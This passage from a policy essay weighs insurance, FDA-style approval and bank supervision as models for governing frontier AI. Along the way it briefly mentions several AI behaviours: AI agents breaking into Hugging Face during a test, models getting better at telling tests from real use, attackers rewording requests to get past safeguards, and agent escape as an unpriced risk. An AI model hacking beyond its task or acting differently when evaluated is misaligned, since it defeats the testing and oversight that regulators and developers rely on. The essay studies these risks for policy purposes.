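In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that markets can adapt faster than governments. Trout works for a company that Dattani and Kvist founded, so all three have a stake in the claim, but some evidence supports it. On 10 July 2026, six days before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

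Insurers did withdraw quickly, however, and withdrawing takes much less knowledge than setting a good safety standard. CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature as a business. On the same timetable, an AI insurance market would mature around 2046.

Insurers also lack a typical loss on which to base premiums. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic's settlement cost $1.5 billion. Trout considers the shortage of data a weak objection, because every new risk starts without data and nuclear insurers managed without it. He adds that anyone can test an AI system cheaply by trying to make it misbehave, which nobody could do with a reactor. He is probably right about customer-service chatbots, but frontier models are harder to test. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not evaluate them, because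 developers restrict access to some models and the public tests have become too easy. A developer may also replace a model within months of an insurer testing it.

Trout's own case studies suggest that insurers price a danger reasonably well once they have recognised it, even with poor data, but that dangers they have overlooked can ruin them. Before September 2001, insurers had not priced the risk of large terrorist attacks. After they lost $32.5 billion in the attacks that month, many stopped selling terrorism cover, construction projects stalled, and Congress created a federal backstop in 2002. CSIS recommends preparing a similar backstop for AI. This would help to pay victims, but it would also give developers less reason to be careful unless the government charged them according to their risk.

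Supporters and critics of insurance want some of the same legislation. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to make companies report AI harms and carry out audits and tests. Trout wants transparency rules and clearer liability, and CSIS wants a federal database of AI incidents. Insurers would therefore need new legislation before they could regulate AI well, however quickly they rewrite their policies. Congress did not pass a broad incident-reporting law for cybersecurity until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting.

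## Approval before sale and the example of medicines

Courts judge a product after it has hurt somebody, and insurers struggle to judge frontier models. Drug regulators judge a medicine before it is sold. The company has to show that the medicine is safe and effective, and the regulator can refuse approval because the evidence is poor, without proving that the medicine is dangerous. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) routinely assesses products that nobody fully understands, so its record is a good test of whether ordinary governance can handle the opacity of AI.

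### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals, often for several years. It then sends the results and its plans for human trials to the FDA and waits 30 days, during which the agency can block the trials. An independent ethics committee must also approve them.

In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen volunteers, most of them healthy, to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they try it on patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 is the main test and usually takes one to four years. Researchers assign patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo, and see which group does better.

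The FDA's doctors, statisticians and chemists then take eight months to a year to review the evidence. They also settle the label, which lists the approved uses, doses and known side effects. After the drug goes on sale, the company must pass reports of harm to the FDA, which can demand new studies, add warnings or withdraw approval.

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry association, counted how many drugs passed each stage between 2011 and 2020:

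| Stage | Typical number of people | Share of drugs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | 52% |
| Phase 2 | up to several hundred | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 58% |
| FDA review | none | 91% |

Multiplying the shares gives a success rate of about 8 per cent, and the successful drugs took an average of ten and a half years to get from phase 1 to approval. Companies drop some drugs for commercial reasons, but most of the failures surprised them, even though they had a strong incentive to pick drugs that would succeed. AI developers may be no better at judging their own products.

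### Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. The company checked the mixture's taste but not its toxicity, which no law required it to test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. Inspectors recovered more than 230 of the 240 gallons made.

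After five years of debate, Congress passed a stronger drug law in 1938. It required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could start selling it if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe physical abnormalities, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025). The American company Richardson-Merrell applied in 1960 to sell the drug in the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, first rejected the application in November 1960 because the evidence of safety was inadequate. Early in 1961 she read a report linking the drug to nerve damage and kept asking the company for more evidence. The German manufacturer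 withdrew the drug in November 1961, after doctors linked it to the birth defects.

Kelsey prevented most, but not all, of the harm in the United States. Richardson-Merrell had already given about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for "investigational" use, which the 1938 law barely regulated. The FDA later counted 17 affected American births.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 closed that gap by putting human trials under FDA supervision. They also ended the automatic approval of drugs on which the FDA had not acted, and required companies to prove in well-controlled trials that a drug works. The FDA then applied the new standard to drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938. It judged about 1,050 of roughly 3,400 products ineffective, including some that doctors had prescribed for decades.

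### Judging a drug by its effects

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo, so the groups should differ only in their treatment. If 300 of 1,000 patients recover on the placebo and 400 of 1,000 recover on the drug, luck is very unlikely to explain the difference. Researchers can conclude that the drug helped without knowing how it works.

Doctors have long used medicines without knowing how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not explain how it relieves pain until 1971. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and scientists still disagree about how it works. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues estimated in 2012 that 7 per cent of approved drugs had no known primary target in the body and up to 18 per cent lacked a well-defined mechanism.

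The comparison with medicines is the optimists' best answer to the worry that AI models are opaque. Nobody can explain in detail why a frontier model gives a particular reply, but the FDA approves drugs with equally incomplete knowledge of how they work, and most of those drugs do more good than harm. Regulators may need only a good measurement of what the product does.

Researchers can already run such trials on AI. In early 2024 OpenAI gave 100 biologists and biology students tasks related to making a biological weapon. Half could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. The GPT-4 group did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers did not need to know how GPT-4 worked to run the trial, though the result does not show how much later models would help.

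The answer is awkward, however, for Narayanan and Kapoor, who resist licensing for AI models. Companies run expensive drug trials because they cannot sell the drug otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor could support compulsory testing without a licence, but a company that failed such a test could still release its product.

### What approval costs and what it misses

Wouters and colleagues studied 63 drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018 and estimated a median development cost of $985 million per drug, including the cost of failures. An earlier study by DiMasi and colleagues, which used confidential data from ten large companies, estimated $2.6 billion.

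Delays in approval also harm patients. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the 1962 amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. He saw no sign that the later drugs were better, and he compared the net effect on patients to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on prescriptions. If a drug would save 5,000 lives a year and approval takes two years longer than it should, 10,000 people die, but nobody can identify them. Regulators do have to face the victims of a harmful drug they approve, which gives them a reason to be too cautious.

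Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and that it also fell in other countries. Peltzman had counted drugs without considering how useful they were, and the FDA's review of older drugs suggests that many of those lost would have been of little use. Americans waited years longer than Europeans for beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, and thousands of them probably died as a result. But the delay also protected some patients, because Americans never received practolol, an early beta blocker that damaged patients' eyes in Britain.

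Part of Peltzman's case survived the criticism. Researchers who later compared the United States with Britain still attributed some of the American decline to regulation. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to deadlines for its reviews. Review times fell by about half. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn later found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to run into safety problems, so the faster reviews may have made some approvals less safe.

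Eguiluz and colleagues overstate the success of the 1962 reforms when they write that the reforms ensured that a disaster like thalidomide would not happen again. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. An FDA scientist and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

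Vioxx was an extreme case, but safety problems often emerge after approval. Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By 2017, 71 of them, or 32 per cent, had needed safety action, which meant a withdrawal, a new warning of the most serious kind or a public safety notice. Only three left the market. For half of the 71, the first action came more than four years after approval. Approval is therefore the first stage of a longer process in which doctors and patients keep finding harms that the trials missed.

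### How much a clean test proves

Trials miss harms partly because they are small. If a product fails each test with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 1,000 and *n* at 3,000, that chance is about 5 per cent. So if a product passes all 3,000 tests, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. They can estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of tests.

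| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 30,000 | 90,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

A large phase 3 trial has about 3,000 patients, and only some of them receive the new drug. Such a trial can easily miss a reaction like the fatal blood disorder that the antibiotic chloramphenicol causes in about one patient in 30,000.

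Aviation has a much stricter standard, under which a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours (Levy and Perl, 2026, *Bounding the Black Box*). Confirming that rate by testing would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years with one aircraft, so engineers analyse the design instead. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This method works only if engineers understand the parts and know that they fail independently. Nobody can yet analyse a frontier model this way, so its testers have to count failures, as drug researchers do.

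AI testers do have one large advantage over drug researchers, because software trials are cheap and quick. A developer could put three million questions to a chatbot in days. Even three million tasks of four hours each would take only 50 days with 10,000 copies of the model running at once. The harder problem is that the statistics depend on assumptions that AI tests often break:

- The trials are independent. If 3,000 test questions are variations on 30 themes, they may be worth far fewer. With a correlation of 0.5 within each theme, the usual correction reduces them to about 59 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20.
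- The trials resemble real use. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes of wording switched leading models between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time. A developer that tests only one wording learns little about the others.
- The testers notice every failure. Several organisations that AI agents entered in 2026 never realised it.
- Nobody is looking for the failure. A side effect does not search for vulnerable patients, but an attacker searches for the request that gets past a safeguard. If one request in a million works, an attacker who can try three million at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

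Levy and Perl propose a method that needs fewer trials. A regulator sets an acceptable failure rate and the conditions of use. The tester then records how close each answer came to being wrong and fits a bell curve to the results to estimate how often the system will fail. For a small aviation network with 300 artificial neurons, the estimate was within 1 per cent of the exact figure. But the method relies on the results following a bell curve, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that this is not always the case, for instance when language models read misspelled text. They make no claim about deliberate attacks.

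No feasible number of trials can show that an AI system's risk of catastrophe is acceptably low. Suppose a model performs a billion tasks a year and society will accept at most a 1 per cent annual chance that one of them causes a disaster. The chance of disaster per task then has to be below 1 in 100 billion. Establishing that would take 300 billion trials without a disaster, or 300 years of the model's normal use. Testing of the kind the FDA requires can show that a system's ordinary errors are acceptably rare, but it cannot rule out a rare disaster.

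### Where AI models differ from medicines

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell considered whether FDA-style approval would suit AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as compulsory experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They thought that simply copying the FDA model would work badly for frontier AI because regulators would struggle to define the product, the harms are deeply uncertain, risks can spread between systems and users, and several companies share the work of building and deploying a model. They did not rule approval out, and they expected better tests and experience with other AI rules to make it more practical.

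The FDA approves a drug for particular diseases, whereas people use a frontier model for almost anything. But doctors may also prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, and about a fifth of American prescriptions are for such uses, although companies generally may not promote them. A regulator could similarly approve a model for particular uses, such as tutoring or reading X-rays, which is close to the sector-by-sector regulation that Narayanan and Kapoor want. However, people get most drugs through a doctor and a pharmacist, who can prevent some misuse, and nobody performs that role when a hacker uses a general-purpose model.

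A drug also keeps the same formula for decades, while developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit can become misleading "within days or weeks". They recommend new reviews after major releases and serious incidents, with automated monitoring in between. The FDA lets manufacturers update flu vaccines each year without repeating the full trials, and lets makers of AI medical devices agree in advance on a plan for future updates. These precedents work for changes with predictable effects, so neither would help much with a new generation of frontier models.

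Approval before sale also comes too late if a model does harm while it is still inside the company that built it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and one of the models involved was not yet on sale. Drug regulation covers this earlier stage. Since 1962 a company has needed the FDA's consent before giving an experimental drug to its first volunteer, partly because Richardson-Merrell had distributed 2.5 million thalidomide tablets for trials. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to show that its test environment is secure before running a dangerous model in it.

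AI also lacks agreed endpoints, the outcomes that researchers choose before a trial to decide whether a drug works. Levy and Perl found that no major AI framework puts a number on acceptable risk. The FDA has no single number either, and it tolerates side effects in a cancer drug that it would not accept in a headache pill. But every trial has a defined outcome, such as survival after five years. When that takes too long to measure, the FDA may accept a substitute, such as whether a tumour shrinks.

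Tests for the worst AI dangers nearly always use substitutes, since nobody can let volunteers build a real weapon. Substitutes can be misleading, as an example from medicine shows. Doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, assuming this would save lives. In 1989 a trial found that patients on two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo. Nobody will run the trial that would expose such a mistake in AI weapons tests.

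Frontier models have also become better at distinguishing a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Drug researchers hide from patients and doctors who is receiving which treatment, because people behave differently when they know. AI testers can try to disguise their tests too, but they have to hide them from the product being tested, which drug researchers have never had to do.

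If testing before release cannot establish whether an AI system is safe, monitoring afterwards matters more, and regulators have neglected it even for medical AI. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a study which found that only 9 per cent of FDA-registered AI health tools have a plan for monitoring after release. Williams and Scurrell argue that some harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, build up over months, so tests before release would never detect them. Monitoring is also of limited use if nobody can recall the product. FDA inspectors collected nearly all of the poisoned sulfanilamide, but they could not collect every copy of an open-weight model.

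### American proposals and government testing

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the nearest American equivalent to drug approval. Their bill, the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), covers AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these systems would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and could not release a system without doing so. They would also have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The department would test for dangers including loss of human control and use as a weapon by foreign enemies.

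But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could release its model even after an alarming report. The programme would be closer to the government's boiler experiments of the 1830s than to the FDA, since its main purpose is to collect the evidence that a later licensing system would need. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

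The bill has other weaknesses. It defines release as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally. The minimum fine is $1 million a day, which is less than 1 per cent of the more than $100 million a day that OpenAI earned in the third quarter of 2026. A court could impose more, and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the minimum as high enough to hurt the largest companies. Daniel Ho of Stanford University wants lawmakers to pair testing with a system for reporting harm after release, which the bill lacks. By June 2026 the bill had gone no further than its referral to committee on the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

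The Trump administration came close to the idea in May 2026, after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that future models should be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", according to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule* reports that the technology industry and other White House officials pushed back.

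A draft executive order would then have given the government 90 days of voluntary access to the most capable models before launch. Trump postponed the signing hours beforehand, saying the order could have been a "blocker" (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to at most 30 days, and a clause bars reading it as authority for compulsory licensing (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

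Even a short delay hurts an AI developer more than it hurts a drug company. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 weeks after GPT-6.1 Terra, so under a 90-day rule the government would have begun reviewing GPT-6.2 before GPT-6.1 Terra was on sale. Drug companies can make up for a year of review during a decade or more of patent protection.

The order was supposed to be voluntary, but within weeks the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic shut both models down, saying it could not otherwise enforce the ban. Fable returned with tighter safeguards after private negotiations, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) argues that the country now has "a licensing system in disguise".

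Londoño, of the Cato Institute, opposes an FDA for AI but concedes that a formal agency would have to give technical reasons in public and let companies appeal. Görgen, a Brazilian government policy specialist with very different politics, similarly notes that the FDA consults the public on its rules, publishes its evaluations and can lose in court, while the draft order would have given testing to the National Security Agency, whose evaluations are secret.

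The export controls burdened law-abiding customers and bypassed Congress, so by Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria they were more extraordinary than a licensing law would have been. This is one episode under one administration, but it weakens the assumption that developers in a country without a licensing law will be free to release what they like.

The government's AI testing centre is also very small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The FDA spends more than $2 billion a year on human drugs and charges companies over $4 million to review a major application, so three such fees would exceed the AI centre's annual budget. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center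 for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

American developers also submit models to Britain's AI Security Institute. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models first, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the White House had dropped the request by 11 October.

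Congress has since moved away from approval and towards private audits. A June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo checks by independent verification organisations. These are private bodies that the government's testing centre would license (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Federal testing would be voluntary, and the act would override state laws on model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

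The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A drug company also pays for its own trials, but it cannot sell the drug until a government reviewer has examined the results. The accord gives no government reviewer the power to stop a release.

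## Supervision of risk-taking firms and the 2008 financial crisis

Bank regulators practise prudential supervision, which means that they oversee how a bank controls its risks and leave most decisions about individual products to its managers. They cannot approve products one at a time, as drug regulators do, because a large bank makes thousands of loans and trades a day and keeps inventing new kinds. AI developers also change their products constantly, and many proposals for governing them borrow from banking, whose record includes the 2008 financial crisis, the worst since the 1930s.

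### How supervisors oversee a bank

Supervision starts with capital, the money that belongs to a bank's shareholders rather than to its depositors and lenders. A bank with $100 of loans and $8 of capital can lose up to $8 and still repay everyone it borrowed from. Regulators set a minimum, partly so that shareholders have something to lose. Examiners read loan files, question managers and give the bank a confidential grade. They can order it to raise more capital or to stop a practice.

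In the 1990s American supervisors began to rely more on banks' own risk controls. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to explain the crash, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan argued that examiners should stop duplicating banks' work and help them do it better. The Basel II international standards, agreed in 2004, let banks with sophisticated risk models hold less capital. No American bank had fully adopted the advanced version before the crisis. But Richard Spillenkothen, a former head of supervision at the Federal Reserve, counted accepting Basel II's premises among the regulators' biggest mistakes and blamed "an excessive faith in internal bank risk models".

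The approach made sense because a bank knows its loans better than a visiting examiner does, just as an AI developer knows its models better than an official. But it works only if the bank's risk staff measure the right thing and its managers listen to them.

### From home loans to the crash

Lenders used to keep the mortgages they made, so they lost money when borrowers defaulted. By the early 2000s, many sold their loans within weeks and earned a fee whether or not the borrower repaid. They lent to people with poor credit records, often without checking their incomes. In 2005 and 2006, nearly one borrower in ten took out a loan with payments so low that the debt could grow every month.

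Wall Street banks pooled thousands of these loans and sold investors a share of the repayments, a process called securitisation. They divided each pool into layers, or tranches. Investors in the lowest tranche took the first losses in return for a higher interest rate, and those in the top tranche lost money only after investors in all the others had lost everything. Banks then gathered lower tranches into new pools, called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and divided those into tranches too.

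Suppose a pool holds 100 loans, each with a 5 per cent chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if more than 20 default. If the loans default independently, the top tranche loses money in about one pool in 50 million. Now suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that house prices rise and 2 per cent of loans default, and a 10 per cent chance that prices fall and 32 per cent default. The average default rate is still 5 per cent, but the top tranche now loses money about one time in ten. An analyst with data only from years of rising prices would have no record of the 32 per cent default rate.

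Real models were less crude but had the same kind of flaw. American house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide since the 1930s, and many banks sincerely believed that sound loans in one region would make up for losses in another. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS suffered some of the largest losses because they had kept top tranches they considered almost riskless.

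Investors relied on credit-rating agencies to judge these securities, but the banks that issued them chose and paid the agencies. An agency that was too strict could lose the work to a rival. Between 2000 and 2007 Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. A US Senate subcommittee reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that from July 2007 Moody's and Standard & Poor's downgraded most of the mortgage securities they had rated AAA, the highest grade, to junk.

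The rating agencies could have known more about the loans. Clayton Holdings, which checked samples of loans for Wall Street banks, rejected 28 per cent of those it reviewed between January 2006 and June 2007. The banks accepted 39 per cent of the rejected loans anyway, and they often had only 2 or 3 per cent of a pool checked. At these rates, a bank that sent Clayton 30 loans from a pool of 1,000 would have removed about 5 bad loans and kept about 275, if the unchecked loans were just as bad. Keith Johnson, Clayton's former president, said the rating agencies thought his data were "great" but did not want them, presumably because lower ratings would have lost them business.

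The investment banks had very little capital to absorb the losses. According to the commission's figures in Worth's *Lessons from the Fall*, the largest had as little as $1 of capital for every $40 of assets, so a fall of less than 3 per cent in the value of those assets could ruin them. Thin capital was profitable in good years, which made cautious banks look badly run. A bank that earned half a percentage point more on its assets than it paid on its debts made an extra 20 cents a year on each dollar of capital at 40 to 1, but only 5 cents at 10 to 1.

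At the end of 2007, Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of capital and $383.6 billion of liabilities, including up to $70 billion in overnight loans (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission figures, cited in Slate's *Hock Around the Clock*). Its lenders could refuse to renew those loans any morning, and in March 2008 many did. Lehman Brothers failed that September, and the government rescued AIG, an insurer that had guaranteed mortgage securities. By January 2011, about four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure, and nearly $11 trillion of household wealth had disappeared.

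### Warnings that managers overruled

Richard Bowen supervised about 220 people at Citigroup who checked the loans it bought from other lenders. In 2006 they found that 40 to 60 per cent of the files they sampled from one large group of loans failed the check or lacked critical documents. He testified that in another part of the business a chief risk officer changed many rejections to approvals. *How FCIC Spurned Its One Chance at Greatness* (New Economic Perspectives, 2015) quotes his account of an earlier decision that Citigroup would have to "hold our nose" and buy the loans "if we want to stay in business". After he warned managers, his staff shrank to two people.

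In July 2007 Charles Prince, who would resign as Citigroup's chief executive that November, said that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance", and that Citigroup was still dancing. The Independent later chose the remark as the one that best captured the crisis, though Prince was talking about loans for corporate buyouts rather than mortgages. He also expected things to get "complicated" when the music stopped. Henry Paulson, then Treasury secretary, recalled in his memoir that Prince had asked at a dinner that June whether regulators could order the banks not to take such risks. Like the careful firm in the earlier race example, Prince thought he would lose by stopping alone, and he wanted a rule that would bind his rivals too.

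PIMCO, a large investment firm, announced in 2005 that it would manage no new CDOs, partly because the quality of mortgage securities was falling. *The Madness*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, quotes a rival from Maxim Group who called leaving a profitable deal on moral grounds "a cop-out". Two of Maxim's eight mortgage CDOs later defaulted on interest payments, and the other six were downgraded to junk. PIMCO could leave because most of its business lay elsewhere. Google could perhaps do the same in AI, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business outside AI.

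Supervisors saw many of the problems. Between 2004 and 2008, examiners from the Office of Thrift Supervision recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual and its subprime lender, Long Beach, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Washington Mutual kept lending until it failed in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the same regulator in 2007, after an internal paper described the office as less "intrusive" than the Federal Reserve. Like the steamboat inspectors of the 1840s, the office was paid by the companies it oversaw, and those companies could choose someone else.

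In 2005 the banking agencies drafted a warning about risky mortgages, but only as nonbinding guidance. Lenders fought it, and the agencies did not issue it until 2006. Susan Bies, then a Federal Reserve governor, told the commission that some officials worried about giving an advantage to lenders the Federal Reserve did not regulate.

### What carries over to AI

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that regulators had "ample power" they chose not to use. Competition overrode risk management even at companies with risk departments, outside auditors and government examiners. AI developers compete at least as hard and have no government examiners working inside them. If banks overruled their risk officers while rivals were profiting, AI developers could overrule their safety teams too.

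Some of the failures were specific to banking, though. Bear Stearns collapsed within days because its lenders could withdraw their money overnight. AI developers raise much of their money from shareholders, who can sell their shares but cannot demand their money back from the company. A developer that falls behind therefore has more time to recover than a bank in trouble, although OpenAI must pay for the computing it has ordered even in bad years.

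Deposit insurance gives ordinary savers little reason to ask how their bank lends, but investors in AI have no such guarantee. Large banks could also borrow cheaply because lenders expected the government to rescue them, whereas nobody has promised to rescue an AI developer. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for the company's spending on chips, but withdrew the suggestion within hours.

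An AI developer therefore has less reason than a bank to gamble with its own survival, but that does little to protect outsiders. Even the prospect of losing its own money on bad mortgages did not restrain Citigroup, and much of the harm from a careless AI developer would fall on other people. A firm can also manage its own risk well and still pass a great deal of risk to others. JPMorgan came through 2008 better than most banks, but it had accepted 51 per cent of the loans that Clayton rejected, the highest rate of the nine banks in the commission's table.

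Three members of the commission, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, disputed its diagnosis in *Dissenting Statement*. They pointed out that Europe had a credit bubble too, so weak American regulation could not be the main explanation. This is a fair point about regulation, but it weakens the lesson about competition less. European banks competed in the same markets and many bought the same securities, which suggests that competition and a shared mistake can cause several regulators to fail at once.

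### The repairs and their record

Optimists can read 2008 as a severe failure that ordinary governance then repaired. The Basel III international standards raised the minimum for the highest-quality capital from 2 to 4.5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets and added buffers above that minimum. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed. The act abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, required lenders to check that borrowers could repay, and gave regulators a procedure for closing a large financial firm that is failing.

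The most inventive reform was the stress test. The Federal Reserve writes a scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, estimates what each large bank would lose, and limits dividends at banks that would end up with too little capital. Because the regulator chooses the scenario, a bank cannot rely on data from calm years to show that it has enough capital. After the first test, in 2009, regulators required ten of the 19 largest banks to raise a total of $75 billion. Over the following decade, the big banks' main capital ratio rose from about 5 per cent to more than 12 per cent.

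In 2020 American unemployment reached 14.7 per cent, but no large bank failed. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since Congress and the Federal Reserve also put trillions of dollars into the economy.

Supervision faced a harsher test in March 2023, when depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day and tried to withdraw about $100 billion the next. The bank had lost money because interest rates rose, while recent stress tests had concentrated on recessions in which rates fell. It had not undergone a stress test anyway, partly because a 2018 law had relaxed the rules for banks of its size. The Federal Reserve's own review found 31 unresolved supervisory warnings at the bank, about three times the number at similar banks, and concluded that examiners had not acted forcefully enough. The government guaranteed all the bank's deposits, and no general crisis followed.

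The reforms made the financial system stronger but did not end the habits that caused the crisis. Examiners still wrote warnings that managers ignored, and Congress loosened rules once memory of the crisis had faded. Issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities, a defect the reforms left almost unchanged. Dodd-Frank told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study whether an independent board should assign the agencies instead, but the Commission never adopted the idea.

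Bank regulators could also describe a recession, estimate the resulting losses in dollars, and require banks to hold that much capital. AI regulators cannot yet do the same for the escape of an AI agent, because nobody knows what kind of reserve a developer should hold against it, or how much.

### Promises that AI developers make

Safety frameworks are the AI industry's version of a bank's internal risk controls. Anthropic's included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the company dropped the pledge in February 2026. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that "unilateral commitments" did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Prince had justified Citigroup's lending in much the same way.

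Thomas, a Harvard law student, adds that OpenAI cut the time it spent on safety tests before release. He overstates the pressure of competition when he says it left Anthropic "no choice", because PIMCO had a choice and Anthropic later delayed training a model over security concerns. But a company that hasn't committed to caution can abandon it without breaking its word, and outsiders have no promise to hold it to.

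The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, was meant to add outside checks. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
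- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

Citigroup had equivalents of all four in 2007, as well as government examiners, which the accord does not provide. Bowen's written warning that November reached the bank's chief risk officer and Robert Rubin, one of its most senior directors, but the layers could not make anyone act on it.

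According to National Law Review, the accord has no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. It leaves open who qualifies as an auditor and what the board committee must do about a serious finding. These gaps are understandable in a one-page document, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Until then, its main practical effect may be to create records. Directors who ignored an auditor's written warning would find it hard to claim ignorance later.

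### Independent verification and who pays for it

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide which auditors have enough expertise to call themselves independent verification organisations. The agency must also write procedures for suspending those that mislead it, have conflicts of interest or do poor work. Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's sponsor, calls it the first of its kind in the country (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*), although Connecticut had enacted a pilot scheme that spring.

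The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, does not require developers to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write its criteria, and an organisation files its first report at least a year after it qualifies, so the first reports may not arrive until 2029. Those reports cover the organisation's methods, governance and funding, but need not include what it found at any developer.

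The law also contains no liability shield. Earlier proposals would have protected certified developers from lawsuits, and many descriptions of the bill still include that protection. Under the final version, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer could show a jury its audit as evidence of care, and the jury could decide that the audit was not enough.

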